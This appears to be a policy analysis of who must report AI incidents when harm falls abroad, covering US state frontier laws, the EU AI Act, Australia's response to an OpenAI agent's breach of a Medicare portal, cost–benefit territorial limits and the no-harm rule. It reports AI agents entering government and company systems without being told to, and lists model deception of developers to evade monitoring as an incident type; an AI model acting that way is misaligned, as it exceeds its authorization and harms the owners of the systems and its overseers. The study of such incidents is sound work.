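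Early access to models depends on the developers, nearly all of whom are American or Chinese. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Axios in September 2026 that working closely with the institutes "in the U.S., the U.K. and elsewhere in the world" would become more important, CBS News reported. But a company can decline to give early access, and no developer appears to have announced that it gives Kenya's government a model before release. The NSA's classified results circulate even less widely. Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand have intelligence-sharing agreements with the agency and might see some of them, but Kenya probably would not, though it belongs to the institutes' network.

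## Who must be told when the harm is abroad

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union all require AI developers to report some incidents, and where the victims are rarely affects whether a developer must report. But the reports go to officials in the jurisdiction that passed the law, and almost nothing obliges the developer or those officials to tell the government of the country where people were hurt.

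### Four kinds of critical safety incident

The three states define a *critical safety incident* in almost the same words. AGORA's copy of the California act lists four kinds:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
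- a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

None of the four definitions mentions a place, so a loss of control that injures one hospital patient in Manila would be reportable. Deception of the developer is reportable even if it harms no one, unless it happens during a test designed to provoke it.

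If a thief copied the weights to servers in another country, the developer would have no duty to report the theft until it led to a death or injury. By then it might be too late to warn people near the thief.

The second kind is the hardest to apply. A developer could argue that a catastrophic risk materializes only when the harm exceeds 50 casualties or $1 billion in property damage. But this item sets no minimum for *harm*, so the first death from a release that could kill hundreds might be enough to require a report. In an outbreak, a developer that waits for the fifty-first casualty may report weeks after the disease has crossed a border.

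### Deadlines, recipients and onward transmission

The table shows each state's ordinary reporting duty. The New York column follows IRMI, a publisher for the insurance industry, and the Illinois column follows the text that the state Senate engrossed.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining, or having facts for a reasonable belief, that an incident occurred | 72 hours after learning facts that support a reasonable belief |
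| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | new office in the Department of Financial Services | emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Officials may pass it to | Legislature, governor, federal government, appropriate state agencies | "other governmental entities" | General Assembly, governor, federal government, appropriate state agencies |

The deadlines start when the developer learns of an incident, so a company that takes two months to notice one has not missed any deadline. However, large developers must describe in their frameworks how they identify incidents.

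In all three states, an incident report must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain description of the incident, and whether it involved internal use of the model. None of these items covers where the harm occurred or which countries' residents suffered it. A developer would probably mention this in the description, but a report that left it out could still be complete.

California and Illinois laws don't expressly allow state officials to send a report to a foreign government. The laws list recipients with whom officials may share reports, so officials could argue that the laws don't forbid sharing with others. A court might hold that lawmakers who named four recipients meant to exclude all others. Federal officials could pass on a report they received from a state, but the state laws don't require them to.

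New York's wording is broader. The office can send reports to "other governmental entities" at its discretion. That phrase is not limited to American entities, so the office could plausibly alert a foreign regulator. In deciding, it can consider the need to coordinate with other agencies, and it can hold a report back because of risks to trade secrets or national security.

A foreign government cannot get the reports through a public records request, because all three states exempt them. Each state will publish an annual summary with anonymized figures or send one to its lawmakers, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. These summaries will be too late and too general to warn anyone. People abroad can more easily send information to the states, which must also accept reports from "a member of the public" and set no residence condition. A health official in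 Kenya who suspected that a frontier model had contributed to an outbreak could report it to California.

### The 24-hour duty

All three laws set a shorter deadline for emergencies. Once a developer learns that a critical safety incident could imminently kill or seriously injure someone, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, which can be a police or public safety agency "with jurisdiction". After the governor signed the Illinois act, Crowell & Moring described this as the most urgent deadline a company has to plan for.

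This is the only state reporting rule that might require a developer to contact a foreign government. The clause doesn't name a state office or limit the authorities to American ones. If the people in danger live in Nairobi, Kenyan police and health officials are the ones with jurisdiction to act on the warning.

A developer could avoid that conclusion in several ways. The clause requires disclosure to *an* authority, so telling one is enough, and the FBI has jurisdiction over many crimes that involve American companies. The clause also ends with "as required by law", which a developer could read as covering only disclosures that some other law already demands. A court might reject that reading because the clause would then add nothing. The duty also applies only after a critical safety incident, so a developer that discovers a group planning an attack, before anyone has been hurt, may have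 no duty to report it under these laws.

A call to the FBI could still help people abroad. A 2015 directive requires US intelligence agencies that learn of a credible and specific threat of intentional killing to warn the intended victims or those responsible for protecting them. This duty covers foreigners as well as Americans, but it has exceptions, for example to protect intelligence sources. The directive applies more clearly to a planned release of a pathogen than to a runaway model, because it is hard to describe a malfunction as intentional killing.

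### Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

The EU uses the term *serious incident*. The European Commission's copy of the Act's definitions describes it as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- the death of a person or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of duties under Union law that protect fundamental rights;
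- serious harm to property or the environment.

Under the EU AI Act, one death is enough for a serious incident, even if it occurs outside the Union. The Act's definition of systemic risk, by contrast, requires a significant impact on the Union market. The serious incident definition also covers disruption of critical infrastructure, a term it takes from a 2022 directive. The directive defines such infrastructure by the essential services it supports and does not mention location. A provider could object that the directive regulates infrastructure in the member states, so a blackout in Nairobi might not qualify.

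The item on fundamental rights is tied to the Union because it requires a breach of Union law, but some of the victims could live outside the EU. EU data protection law covers a company established in Dublin when it handles the records of people in Kenya, so a leak of those records could count.

Under Article 55, a provider of a model with systemic risk must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, and to national authorities where appropriate. The Act does not use the phrase "at Union level" here either. A provider could cite the Act's general purpose of preventing harmful effects in the Union to argue that it need not report deaths abroad. The Commission could reasonably reply that a death in Kenya can reveal a flaw in a model that Europeans also use.

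The Code of Practice turns "undue delay" into deadlines for the companies that sign it. They run from the day a provider learns of its model's involvement:

| Event | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

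The location of the harm matters more under Article 73, which covers *high-risk systems*, such as software that screens job applicants. Their providers must report serious incidents to the authorities of the member states "where that incident occurred". If a European company's system caused a death in Kenya, no member state would fit that description, and the provider could conclude that it had no duty to report.

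Unlike the California and Illinois laws, the Act also gives other governments a way to receive information. Under Article 78, the Commission and member states may exchange confidential information with regulators in countries that have signed a suitable confidentiality agreement with them. They are not required to do so, and a country without such an agreement cannot get information this way. States also have duties under international law to notify one another, but these duties do not bind developers.

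### Reporting an outbreak abroad

In Case A, a pathogen kills 200 people in one foreign country. This is a critical safety incident under all three state laws and probably a serious incident in the EU. The EU result is less certain because a provider could argue, as it could under South Korea's draft notice, that the system only did what the group asked. However, the words "directly or indirectly" in the EU definition favor requiring a report.

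Suppose the country is Kenya and the developer sells its model in all four jurisdictions. Once all four laws are in force, the developer has to notify the Office of Emergency Services in California, the New York office, two Illinois recipients and the AI Office in Brussels. None of these offices is responsible for treating Kenyan patients. If the disease is still spreading, the 24-hour duty also applies, and the developer has to choose between notifying an American authority and a Kenyan one. If the outbreak is over, none of these laws requires anyone to tell Kenya that a frontier model was involved.

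A report is more useful in Case B because 5 of the 60 victims live in the regulating jurisdiction, where officials can trace contacts, warn hospitals and look for the group. The governments of the other 55 victims would depend on those officials to pass on the information, or on ordinary cooperation between health agencies.

### The breach of the Medicare portal

In 2026, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program, and retrieved public and non-public data. The victim was a foreign government, and no reporting duty applied. OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, that a review had found no evidence of access to patient records or personal information.

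Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructed the sequence from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. The table uses Australian dates, so the June 19 breach took place on June 18 in the United States.

| Date | Who knew |
|---|---|
| June 19 | nobody, as far as the documents show |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team, after reviewing billions of past runs |
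| September 10 | still only OpenAI, whose email to a public tip-off address goes unnoticed |
| September 11 | Services Australia's cybersecurity staff |
| About September 19 | the prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the Australian AI Safety Institute |
| Late September | the public |

OpenAI waited about four weeks after recording the breach before writing to the agency. The Australian government then took another nine days to tell its senior cybersecurity officials. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in September, a week before the formal notice, according to *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, an article on the news aggregator HeadTopics.

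### Why none of the laws required a report

California's act was the only state frontier law in force at the time. Even if OpenAI was a covered developer and the agent's model exceeded the computing threshold, the breach doesn't appear to fit any of the act's four kinds of incident.

| California's critical safety incidents | The Medicare breach |
|---|---|
| Access to weights that results in death or injury | the agent entered an Australian server, and nobody stole its weights |
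| Harm from a catastrophic risk | no casualties, and damage nowhere near $1 billion |
| Loss of control that causes death or injury | arguably a loss of control, but nobody got hurt |
| Deception of the developer that shows increased catastrophic risk | OpenAI described an intrusion into someone else's system, not deception of OpenAI |

The agent's conduct could count as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, one of the dangerous acts in the definition of catastrophic risk. But the law also requires large-scale harm, or at least an injury if control of the AI is lost. A government that loses control of non-public files has suffered a real harm that does not meet these conditions.

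The border had no effect on this result. If the agent had broken into a portal in Sacramento and taken the same kind of statistics, OpenAI would have had no duty to report that either. New York and Illinois use the same definition, so their laws would not have required a report even if they had been in force.

The EU duty would not have applied, both because the agent was internal and the Act excludes models still in research and development, and because the intrusion caused no death, lasting disruption or serious property damage. OpenAI has signed the Code of Practice, which sets a five-day deadline that mentions cyberattacks, but that deadline applies to serious breaches, and the notice would have gone to Brussels.

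If the breach had qualified for reporting in California, OpenAI would have had to report it by August 27, two weeks before it wrote to Services Australia. But the report would have gone to California's Office of Emergency Services, which could not have repaired the Medicare portal.

Australian law did not fill the gap. Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both acknowledged that they could choose whether to notify. Australia's data breach rules apply mainly to the organization that holds personal information, not to the company whose software breaks in. The Australian Federal Police told a parliamentary inquiry that they had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics.

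### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI found the Australian breach only because its agents had hacked an American company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets. After that attack in July, OpenAI reviewed earlier training incidents and found the breach of the Medicare portal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*.

The victim in the Hugging Face case was a business in the United States, but the thresholds work the same way. Unless the attack injured someone or caused more than $1 billion in property losses, California would require a report only if the models had deceived OpenAI in a way that showed increased catastrophic risk. That condition does not depend on what the models did to Hugging Face. The exemption from public records law would keep any report OpenAI filed from the public. California's later lawsuit over the attack relies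 on other laws.

### What the Australian inquiry heard

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologized to a parliamentary committee in Sydney on October 6. By then the company had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state government websites, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Kwon said OpenAI had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts, but that he now thought it was better "to inform even with partial information".

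He also said the notice had gone to a technical inbox because staff had treated the breach as a technical problem and looked for technical counterparts, KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reported. By the time of the hearing, OpenAI had changed its practice and told the New South Wales government about another incident within 48 hours. Kwon agreed that the Medicare breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not written to the agency.

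By then, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations worldwide of incidents in which its agents did things their users had not intended. The state laws and the EU Act do not require such notices to affected organizations, and the notices don't necessarily reach a government. The Australian government learned of the Medicare breach because the victim was one of its own agencies. If the portal had belonged to a private hospital in Nairobi and only the hospital had been notified, Kenyan authorities would have depended on the hospital to tell them.

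Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the committee that the company had looked for similar breaches of Australian government systems and found none. He said Anthropic would tell Australian authorities of any misaligned activity "within a matter of days, or sooner". Both companies said they would welcome a mandatory reporting rule.

There is a reasonable case for limiting such a rule to serious harm. A regulator that receives a report of every unauthorized request by an agent may miss the dangerous ones, and companies may search less thoroughly for these requests if each discovery creates legal work. But the Medicare breach was worth knowing about even though it did little harm, because it showed that an agent could enter a government system without being told to. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made a similar point when he called the direct implications minor but warned that there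 might be more serious ones in other areas.

### Australia's planned reporting duty

On November 10, Albanese's government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the incident but did not publish the review's findings. Under Recommendation 3, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), the government would "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting" that would include misaligned behavior and cyber incidents caused by agents. Albanese described this more firmly to reporters, as mandatory reporting. He plans to introduce a bill in 2027, and the deadline for reporting incidents is not yet public.

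Because the recommendation has no casualty threshold, it would cover an incident like the Medicare breach, which the American and European rules miss. Recommendation 4 also considers how to encourage prompt reports of near misses. It suggests legal protection for companies that disclose them, modeled on Australia's "limited use" rules, which restrict how agencies can use what a company tells them about a cyberattack.

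The government also proposes a new AI safety regulator that could penalize companies for failing to notify it rapidly. Companies would then have a clear recipient for their reports, which OpenAI's email lacked. The duties would apply to frontier companies "that wish to operate in Australia", according to iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*. A developer that blocked Australian customers might therefore have no duty to report if its agent broke into an Australian system.

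The published outline does not specify whether companies would have to report harm outside Australia. If an agent broke into government systems in Australia and Fiji in the same week, the developer would have to tell the Australian regulator about the breach in Australia. Fiji might not hear about the breach of its own systems from either the developer or the regulator.

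## When a territorial limit changes the result and when it does not

Unlike the separate breaches in Australia and Fiji, a single event can harm many countries at once. A law that counts only domestic harm may still cover such an event if enough of the harm falls at home. How much is enough depends on the size of the event and how the law uses the count. The US state laws compare the number of victims with a threshold, so an event is either covered or not. A cost–benefit test has no threshold, so each death counted adds weight to the case for a safety measure.

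### The limit as a switch

Suppose an event kills *N* people, a fraction *d* of them (the domestic share) live in the regulating jurisdiction, and the law requires more than *T* deaths. Without a territorial limit, the event counts if *N* is greater than *T*. With a limit, it counts only if the number of domestic deaths, *dN*, is greater than *T*. The limit therefore changes the result only when *N* is greater than *T* but *dN* is not.

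A territorial limit changes the result when an event kills more than *T* people but no more than *T* divided by *d*, where *T* is the death threshold and *d* is the domestic share of the deaths. With the states' threshold of more than 50 deaths and a domestic share of 10 percent, the limit matters for events that kill between 51 and 500 people. It makes no difference for smaller events, which never meet the threshold, or for larger ones, which meet it either way.

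In Case B, 5 of the 60 victims live in the regulating jurisdiction. At that one-twelfth share, the territorial limit matters for anything up to 600 deaths. In Case A, no victims live in the jurisdiction, so the limit would exclude the attack however many people it killed abroad, even a million. In Case C, the limit changes nothing for any jurisdiction, since even Estonia, with about 1.4 million people, would lose hundreds of thousands.

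The next table gives the range for an outbreak that kills the same share of people in every country. The figures are based on a world population of 8.2 billion and a threshold of more than 50 deaths. Estonia, which has no frontier AI law, is included as an example of a small country.

| Jurisdiction | Population | Domestic share | The limit matters up to about |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 340 million | 4.1% | 1,200 deaths |
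| California | 39 million | 0.48% | 10,500 deaths |
| Estonia | 1.4 million | 0.017% | 290,000 deaths |

An outbreak that killed 200,000 people worldwide would kill about 34 Estonians, so it would not meet the threshold of an Estonian law that counted only harm within Estonia. The US state laws also count serious injuries, which narrows the range of outbreaks that a territorial limit would exclude. If four people fell seriously ill for each one who died, an outbreak would reach the US threshold at about 240 deaths worldwide instead of 1,200.

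### The limit as a weight

US agencies use the *value of a statistical life* to put a dollar value on reducing the risk of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,420 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, they would together pay $14.2 million to save one life on average. The US Department of Transportation currently uses this figure in its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which it updates for prices and incomes. The figure was $9.1 million in 2012.

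If *V* is the value of a statistical life, the domestic value of a safety measure is:

cut in probability × *d* × *N* × *V*

Without a territorial limit, *d* drops out of the formula. US federal agencies normally keep *d* because Circular A-4, the 2003 guidance that President Trump reinstated, has them focus on US citizens and residents (GW Regulatory Studies Center, 2023). *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4* explains that a 2023 revision, since withdrawn, let agencies include effects on noncitizens abroad in some cases. The circular does not bind California or Estonia, though either could adopt the same approach.

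The table applies the formula to a measure that cuts the probability of an event by one in a million. It uses the American value for every life and ignores discounting, the practice of giving less weight to benefits that come later.

| Event and jurisdiction | Domestic deaths if it happens | Domestic value of the cut | Value counting everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction, United States | 340 million | $4.8 billion | $116 billion |
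| Human extinction, California | 39 million | $550 million | $116 billion |
| Human extinction, Estonia | 1.4 million | $20 million | $116 billion |
| Case B | 5 | $71 | $852 |
| Case A | 0 | $0 | $2,840 |

For the United States, the territorial limit leaves 4 percent of the value of preventing extinction and 8 percent of the value of preventing Case B. Because the full value of preventing extinction is enormous, even 4 percent of it can exceed the cost of most safety measures.

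Suppose a frontier law costs developers $100 million a year. If only Americans count, its benefits cover that cost if it cuts the chance of extinction that year by about one in 48 million. If only Californians count, the cut must be about one in 5.5 million. Preventing Case B with certainty would be worth only $71 million if only American victims count, so the law would fail a domestic test even if it worked perfectly. If all 60 victims count, it would pass if it lowered the probability of the attack that year by at least 12 percentage points. Under a domestic test, no reduction in the probability of Case A would justify any cost.

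An analyst who drops the territorial limit may still count foreign lives for less, because estimates of *V* usually rise with income. If *V* were proportional to income, the calculation would value a Kenyan life at roughly $370,000 and the 200 deaths in Case A at about $74 million instead of $2.84 billion. The American share of the monetary loss from extinction would also rise from 4 percent to about a quarter, roughly the US share of world output.

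### Shulman and Thornley's calculation

The best-known argument that domestic lives are enough to justify spending on preventing catastrophes is in Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* They argue that standard cost–benefit analysis, applied to a single country's population, already justifies far more spending than governments undertake. They were mainly responding to *longtermists*, who give great weight to humanity's distant future and often justify spending on extinction risk by pointing to the huge number of people who might live later.

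They define a *global catastrophe* as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, then calculate as follows:

1. They take published estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord for the next 100 years: a 10 percent risk of existential catastrophe from AI, 3 percent from engineered pandemics, and a 5 percent chance of full-scale nuclear war. Together these give at least a 17 percent risk of global catastrophe, or about 1.85 percent per decade.
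2. They propose a package of measures, including prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, nuclear arms control, and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years.
3. They assume that the package cuts the risk this decade by 0.1 percentage points.
4. World population will stay below 9 billion until 2035, so a catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of Americans if everyone faced the same risk. Among 330 million Americans, the cut saves at least 181,500 lives on average.
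5. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure in the Transportation Department's range at the time, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. If the whole benefit comes after ten years, a 7 percent annual discount reduces this to $646 billion.

The package's benefits exceed its cost by $246 billion even when no foreign lives are counted. The paper calculates that about 80 percent of the American life-years saved would go to people already alive in 2025, and the benefit to those people alone, $517 billion, also exceeds the cost. It considers a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points more realistic. With that reduction, a value of $11.8 million per life, and a 3 percent discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

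The 0.1-point cut in risk is the weakest step. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine many worlds like ours and judge whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. It plausibly would, but they do not estimate how well each measure works. On their most cautious figures, the package breaks even at a cut of about 0.06 points, which leaves little room for error. At today's $14.2 million per life, it breaks even at about 0.03 points.

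The result also depends on Ord's risk estimates. If the risk per decade were 0.1 percent instead of 1.85 percent, the package would have to eliminate it completely to achieve the assumed cut of 0.1 percentage points.

### Replies to the domestic argument

The economist Charles Jones reached a similar conclusion about AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He noted that an American who values her life at $10 million should be willing to pay $100,000, more than a year's average output per person, to avoid a 1 percent risk of death. His model has a one-time risk of extinction at the end of about ten years. In most versions, spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year to reduce the risk was worthwhile, even with no weight on future generations. Spending was not worthwhile when the risk was low and money did little to reduce it.

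Jones's calculation uses the narrowest possible boundary, because the person in his model cares only about herself. The benefit to each person is the same in a country of 1 million as in a country of 300 million, but the larger country has more taxpayers to share the bill.

In *Existential AI risk*, a response to Jones, Judith Chevalier (2025) questioned whether governments would behave this way. She pointed out that a country that pays for Covid vaccines can give them to its own citizens first, but a country that pays to prevent extinction protects everyone, so other countries can let it pay. She tested the point on asteroids, which also threaten the whole planet. By a generous estimate, the United States had spent $3 billion on planetary defense. She guessed that this halved the risk of devastating impacts, which implied a value of only about $0.75 million per American life.

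Her estimate combines two kinds of asteroid impact. An asteroid large enough to risk the collapse of civilization arrives about once in 700,000 years, and she counted that risk in full. A "city-killer" arrives about once in 20,000 years, but the United States covers only 2 percent of the Earth's surface, so she counted 2 percent of that risk. City-killers are 35 times as frequent, but because of this territorial limit they contribute less to her American total.

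She then assumed either impact would kill the whole US population, which overstates the deaths from a city-killer. Excluding city-killers would raise the implied value to about $1.2 million, still far below the official figure.

Chevalier suggests that spending may be low because the public has trouble judging very small probabilities, and she cites a 2023 survey in which 60 percent of American adults wanted asteroid defense to be NASA's top priority. So low spending doesn't prove that extinction matters less than the official values imply. But if a government did value each life at $0.75 million, a one-in-a-million cut in extinction risk would be worth about $255 million to the United States and $29 million to California. The hypothetical law costing $100 million would then still pass a cost-benefit test that counted all American lives, but fail one that counted only Californian lives.

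Richard Posner, a judge who wrote a book on catastrophic risk, conjectured that people might demand nothing for bearing truly tiny risks. If so, multiplying a standard value of life by a minute probability exaggerates what they would pay to avoid such risks. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal article about lawsuits over particle accelerators, rejects this because a life does not become less valuable when the probability of losing it falls. The article multiplies $5 million per life by the population of the whole Earth.

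Each American's share of the $4.8 billion in the table above is $14.20. Some people would probably refuse to pay even that for a change they could never notice. But a government that did nothing for that reason could ignore thousands of small risks that add up to a large one.

### Small jurisdictions, costly measures and future generations

Small countries that count only domestic benefits cannot justify expensive measures alone. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious assumptions, the $400 billion package would cost each American about $1,200 and provide a benefit worth about $2,000. If California paid for it alone, each resident would pay more than $10,000 for the same $2,000 benefit. The package's total domestic value would be about $76 billion for California and less than $3 billion for Estonia.

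Shulman and Thornley accept that some measures need a coalition. Their example is a $1 trillion measure with the same 0.1-point cut, which is too expensive for the United States alone on their cautious figures but worth funding if several countries split the cost. That result depends on valuing a life at $7 million. At $14.2 million, the measure's domestic value is about $1.3 trillion even with the 7 percent discount, so the United States could justify paying for it alone.

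A territorial limit generally changes the result when a measure costs more than its domestic value but less than its value to everyone. If all lives are valued equally, the value to everyone is 24 times the domestic value for the United States, about 210 times for California and nearly 6,000 times for Estonia.

A law that mainly requires paperwork will usually cost too little for a territorial limit to change the result in a large jurisdiction. The most expensive precaution is withholding a model entirely, and in that case a limit can reverse the result even for extinction, as it did with the invented scores for the FRONTIER Act's benefit test. Suppose that a model raises the probability of extinction by one in a million and is worth $70 billion to the world, including $50 billion to Americans. The model fails if the test counts everyone, because the expected loss is $116 billion, but it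 passes if the test counts only Americans, whose expected loss is $4.8 billion.

A consistent domestic test also ignores costs abroad. If Estonia required an American company to test its models, most of the expense would fall on shareholders and customers elsewhere, so Estonia might find the rule worthwhile even though it would get only a tiny share of the benefit. California would have to count much of the lost profit, wages and tax revenue, because several of the largest developers are based there. A domestic test therefore weakens the case for strict rules most in the places with the most control over the models.

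Chevalier warns that if the United States constrains AI development at high cost, other countries with more to gain from quick economic growth might take more risks, which would undo part of the reduction in the probability of catastrophe. A small country with no frontier developer has even less influence on that probability, except through any conditions it can attach to selling in its market.

Counting future generations changes the calculation more than anything else. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* roughly estimates the lives lost if the Earth were destroyed. If 10 billion people live at a time, each for 100 years, and humanity could otherwise last another billion years, the loss is about 10^17 lives, 10 million times the present population. Americans alive today are about three in a billion of that total. The paper is cautious about such sums and raises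 the question of to whom the loss of future lives would be a cost.

A domestic test could also count future Americans. If the United States kept its 4 percent share of humanity forever, counting future people would increase the domestic and worldwide totals by the same factor, and the limit would still exclude 96 percent of lives. But few people would feel confident about where American borders will be in a million years, so for most practical purposes a test limited to domestic lives is also limited to people living now or soon.

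Shulman and Thornley illustrate the difference with refuges, bunkers in which a small group could survive a catastrophe and rebuild. Refuges would save few people alive today, so they fail an ordinary domestic test even though they might prevent extinction. Shulman and Thornley would not have governments fund them on longtermist grounds alone, because voters would reject the sacrifices this could require. A longtermist could reply that believing future people matter equally doesn't commit anyone to unlimited demands on the living, any more than caring equally about foreigners does. Shulman and Thornley make the good point in response that a government still needs a rule for how much risk reduction a billion dollars should buy, and a general principle of moderation doesn't provide one.

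They would instead count what citizens are willing to pay for their moral commitments. If each American would pay $5 a year for refuges, the government could justify spending $1.65 billion a year on them. They take this approach from the law professors Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein, who include commitments to citizens of other countries.

Counting what Americans would pay to prevent deaths abroad brings foreign victims back into a domestic test. If every American would pay $1 to prevent Case A, the measure would be worth $340 million, or $1.7 million for each of the 200 lives. This is much less than $14.2 million but well above zero. The value of foreign victims would also depend on how much Americans know and care about them. A famine on the evening news would probably attract more money than a larger one that reporters didn't cover.

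### Risks between the extremes

Most disasters fall between Case A and extinction. Jones gives Covid-19 deaths as 1.3 million in the United States and more than 7 million worldwide. That makes the domestic share about 18 percent, more than four times the American share of world population. The true share was lower, because many countries failed to count many of their deaths. Even so, a pandemic on this scale passes any threshold of 50 within days, and domestic losses alone justify heavy spending. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that Covid cost the United States $16 trillion. At that cost, cutting the annual probability of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth up to $32 billion a year.

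A territorial limit can change the result for a regional epidemic. Ebola killed more than 11,000 people in West Africa between 2014 and 2016 and two in the United States. If a model had helped someone start that epidemic, an American law that counted only domestic victims would not have covered it. SARS killed 774 people in 2003, including 44 in Canada and none in the United States. A Canadian law that counted only domestic victims and had a threshold of more than 50 would not have covered SARS based on deaths alone, but it probably would have if it also counted people who became seriously ill.

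A developer assessing a pathogen before any outbreak doesn't know whether it would behave like Ebola or Covid. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance of a local outbreak that kills 200 people abroad, and a 10 percent chance of a pandemic that kills a million people worldwide, including 41,000 Americans. The expected toll is about 100,000, including 4,100 Americans. The domestic share of expected deaths is therefore about 4 percent, even though there is a 90 percent chance that no one in the United States would die. If a harm can spread without limit, even a small chance of a pandemic brings the domestic share close to the country's share of world population.

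Neither a nerve-gas attack nor a disease that infects only cassava can spread this way. The domestic share of such harms depends almost entirely on where the attacker strikes, so a territorial limit matters as much before the event as after it.

Whether a territorial limit excludes an attack on a foreign power grid depends partly on which other grids it connects to. Ontario's grid connects to those of neighboring American states, and a 2003 failure that began in Ohio cut power to about 50 million people in both countries. A model that could shut down Ontario's grid would therefore threaten New York too. Most of continental Europe runs on one synchronized grid that includes Switzerland, Turkey and, since 2022, Ukraine, so an attack on the grid in any of these countries could affect the EU market directly. Kenya's grid connects to its neighbors' but not to Europe's or America's. A blackout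 in Nairobi that killed 200 hospital patients would have a domestic share of zero for the United States and the EU, unless some of the patients were visitors from those places.

Foreign disasters can also cause losses at home without killing anyone there. An attack that stopped chip factories in Taiwan might cost American companies billions of dollars in sales. In a cost–benefit test, those losses would add to the domestic value of preventing the attack. The attack might still fall below the US state thresholds, which do not clearly count lost business.

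## What the no-harm rule asks of states that host frontier developers

A government that used a domestic cost–benefit test could value preventing Case A at zero, but international law leaves it less freedom. Under the *no-harm rule*, a state must take reasonable care that activities on its territory or under its control do not cause significant harm in other states. The rule is part of *customary international law*, the practices that states follow because they accept them as legally binding, so it applies to the United States, China and the United Kingdom without any treaty on AI. States owe this duty to one another. Human rights law determines whether they also owe duties to individuals abroad.

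No international court appears to have applied the rule to an AI model. The decisions behind it concerned smoke, sea mines and river pollution, so applying it to frontier developers relies mostly on analogy.

### From a smelter to the climate

In the 1930s, fumes from a privately owned smelter at Trail, British Columbia, were damaging crops and trees in Washington State. The United States and Canada took the dispute to arbitration. The tribunal knew of no international decision on air pollution, so it drew on disputes between US states, such as Georgia's suit over smelters in Tennessee. In 1941 it held that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, to cause injury by fumes in another state, when the injury is serious and shown by clear and convincing evidence. Canada had to make sure that the company complied.

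In 1949, the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court for disputes between states, decided the *Corfu Channel* case, in which two British warships had struck mines in Albanian waters and more than 40 sailors had died. The Court did not establish who had laid the mines, but it concluded that Albania must have known about them and should have warned the ships.

Governments put the rule in general terms in Principle 2 of the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which states may exploit their own resources but must ensure that activities within their jurisdiction or control do not damage the environment of other states. The most detailed version is the *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001), 19 articles by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. They also cover harm to people and property.

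The International Court of Justice considered the procedural side of the rule in *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010). Uruguay had authorized pulp mills on the river that forms its border with Argentina. The Court found that Uruguay had breached its duties to cooperate with Argentina while planning the mills, but not its duties to protect the river. Those duties came from a 1975 treaty between the two countries. But the Court also recognized environmental impact assessment as a duty under international law, as Payne (2010) explained in *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay*.

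On July 23, 2025, the Court gave a unanimous advisory opinion on climate change. It held that states have a customary duty to use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the environment, and that a state can breach this duty by failing to regulate private companies' emissions. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the Court found that states owe the duty to the international community as a whole. The law firm Freshfields notes that the opinion is not legally binding. The opinion also concerned only the environment, and an AI-assisted cyberattack may hurt people without damaging the environment.

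### Jurisdiction over a model

The International Law Commission treats territory as conclusive, so the state where an activity takes place has to take the preventive measures. The United States is therefore responsible for regulating a model that a company trains in Texas, wherever the company's customers live.

More than one state can host a frontier model. A company might train it in the United States, store a copy in Ireland and answer users' questions from servers in Singapore. Under the 2001 articles, each state with jurisdiction must meet its own obligations, and the states should act jointly where appropriate.

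Once someone steals the weights and runs the model in another country, the United States no longer controls what the model does. But the company stored the weights on American territory, and the government had a duty to regulate how it did so. The same is true when a company publishes its weights for anyone to download, because publication happens in the host state even if every later use takes place abroad.

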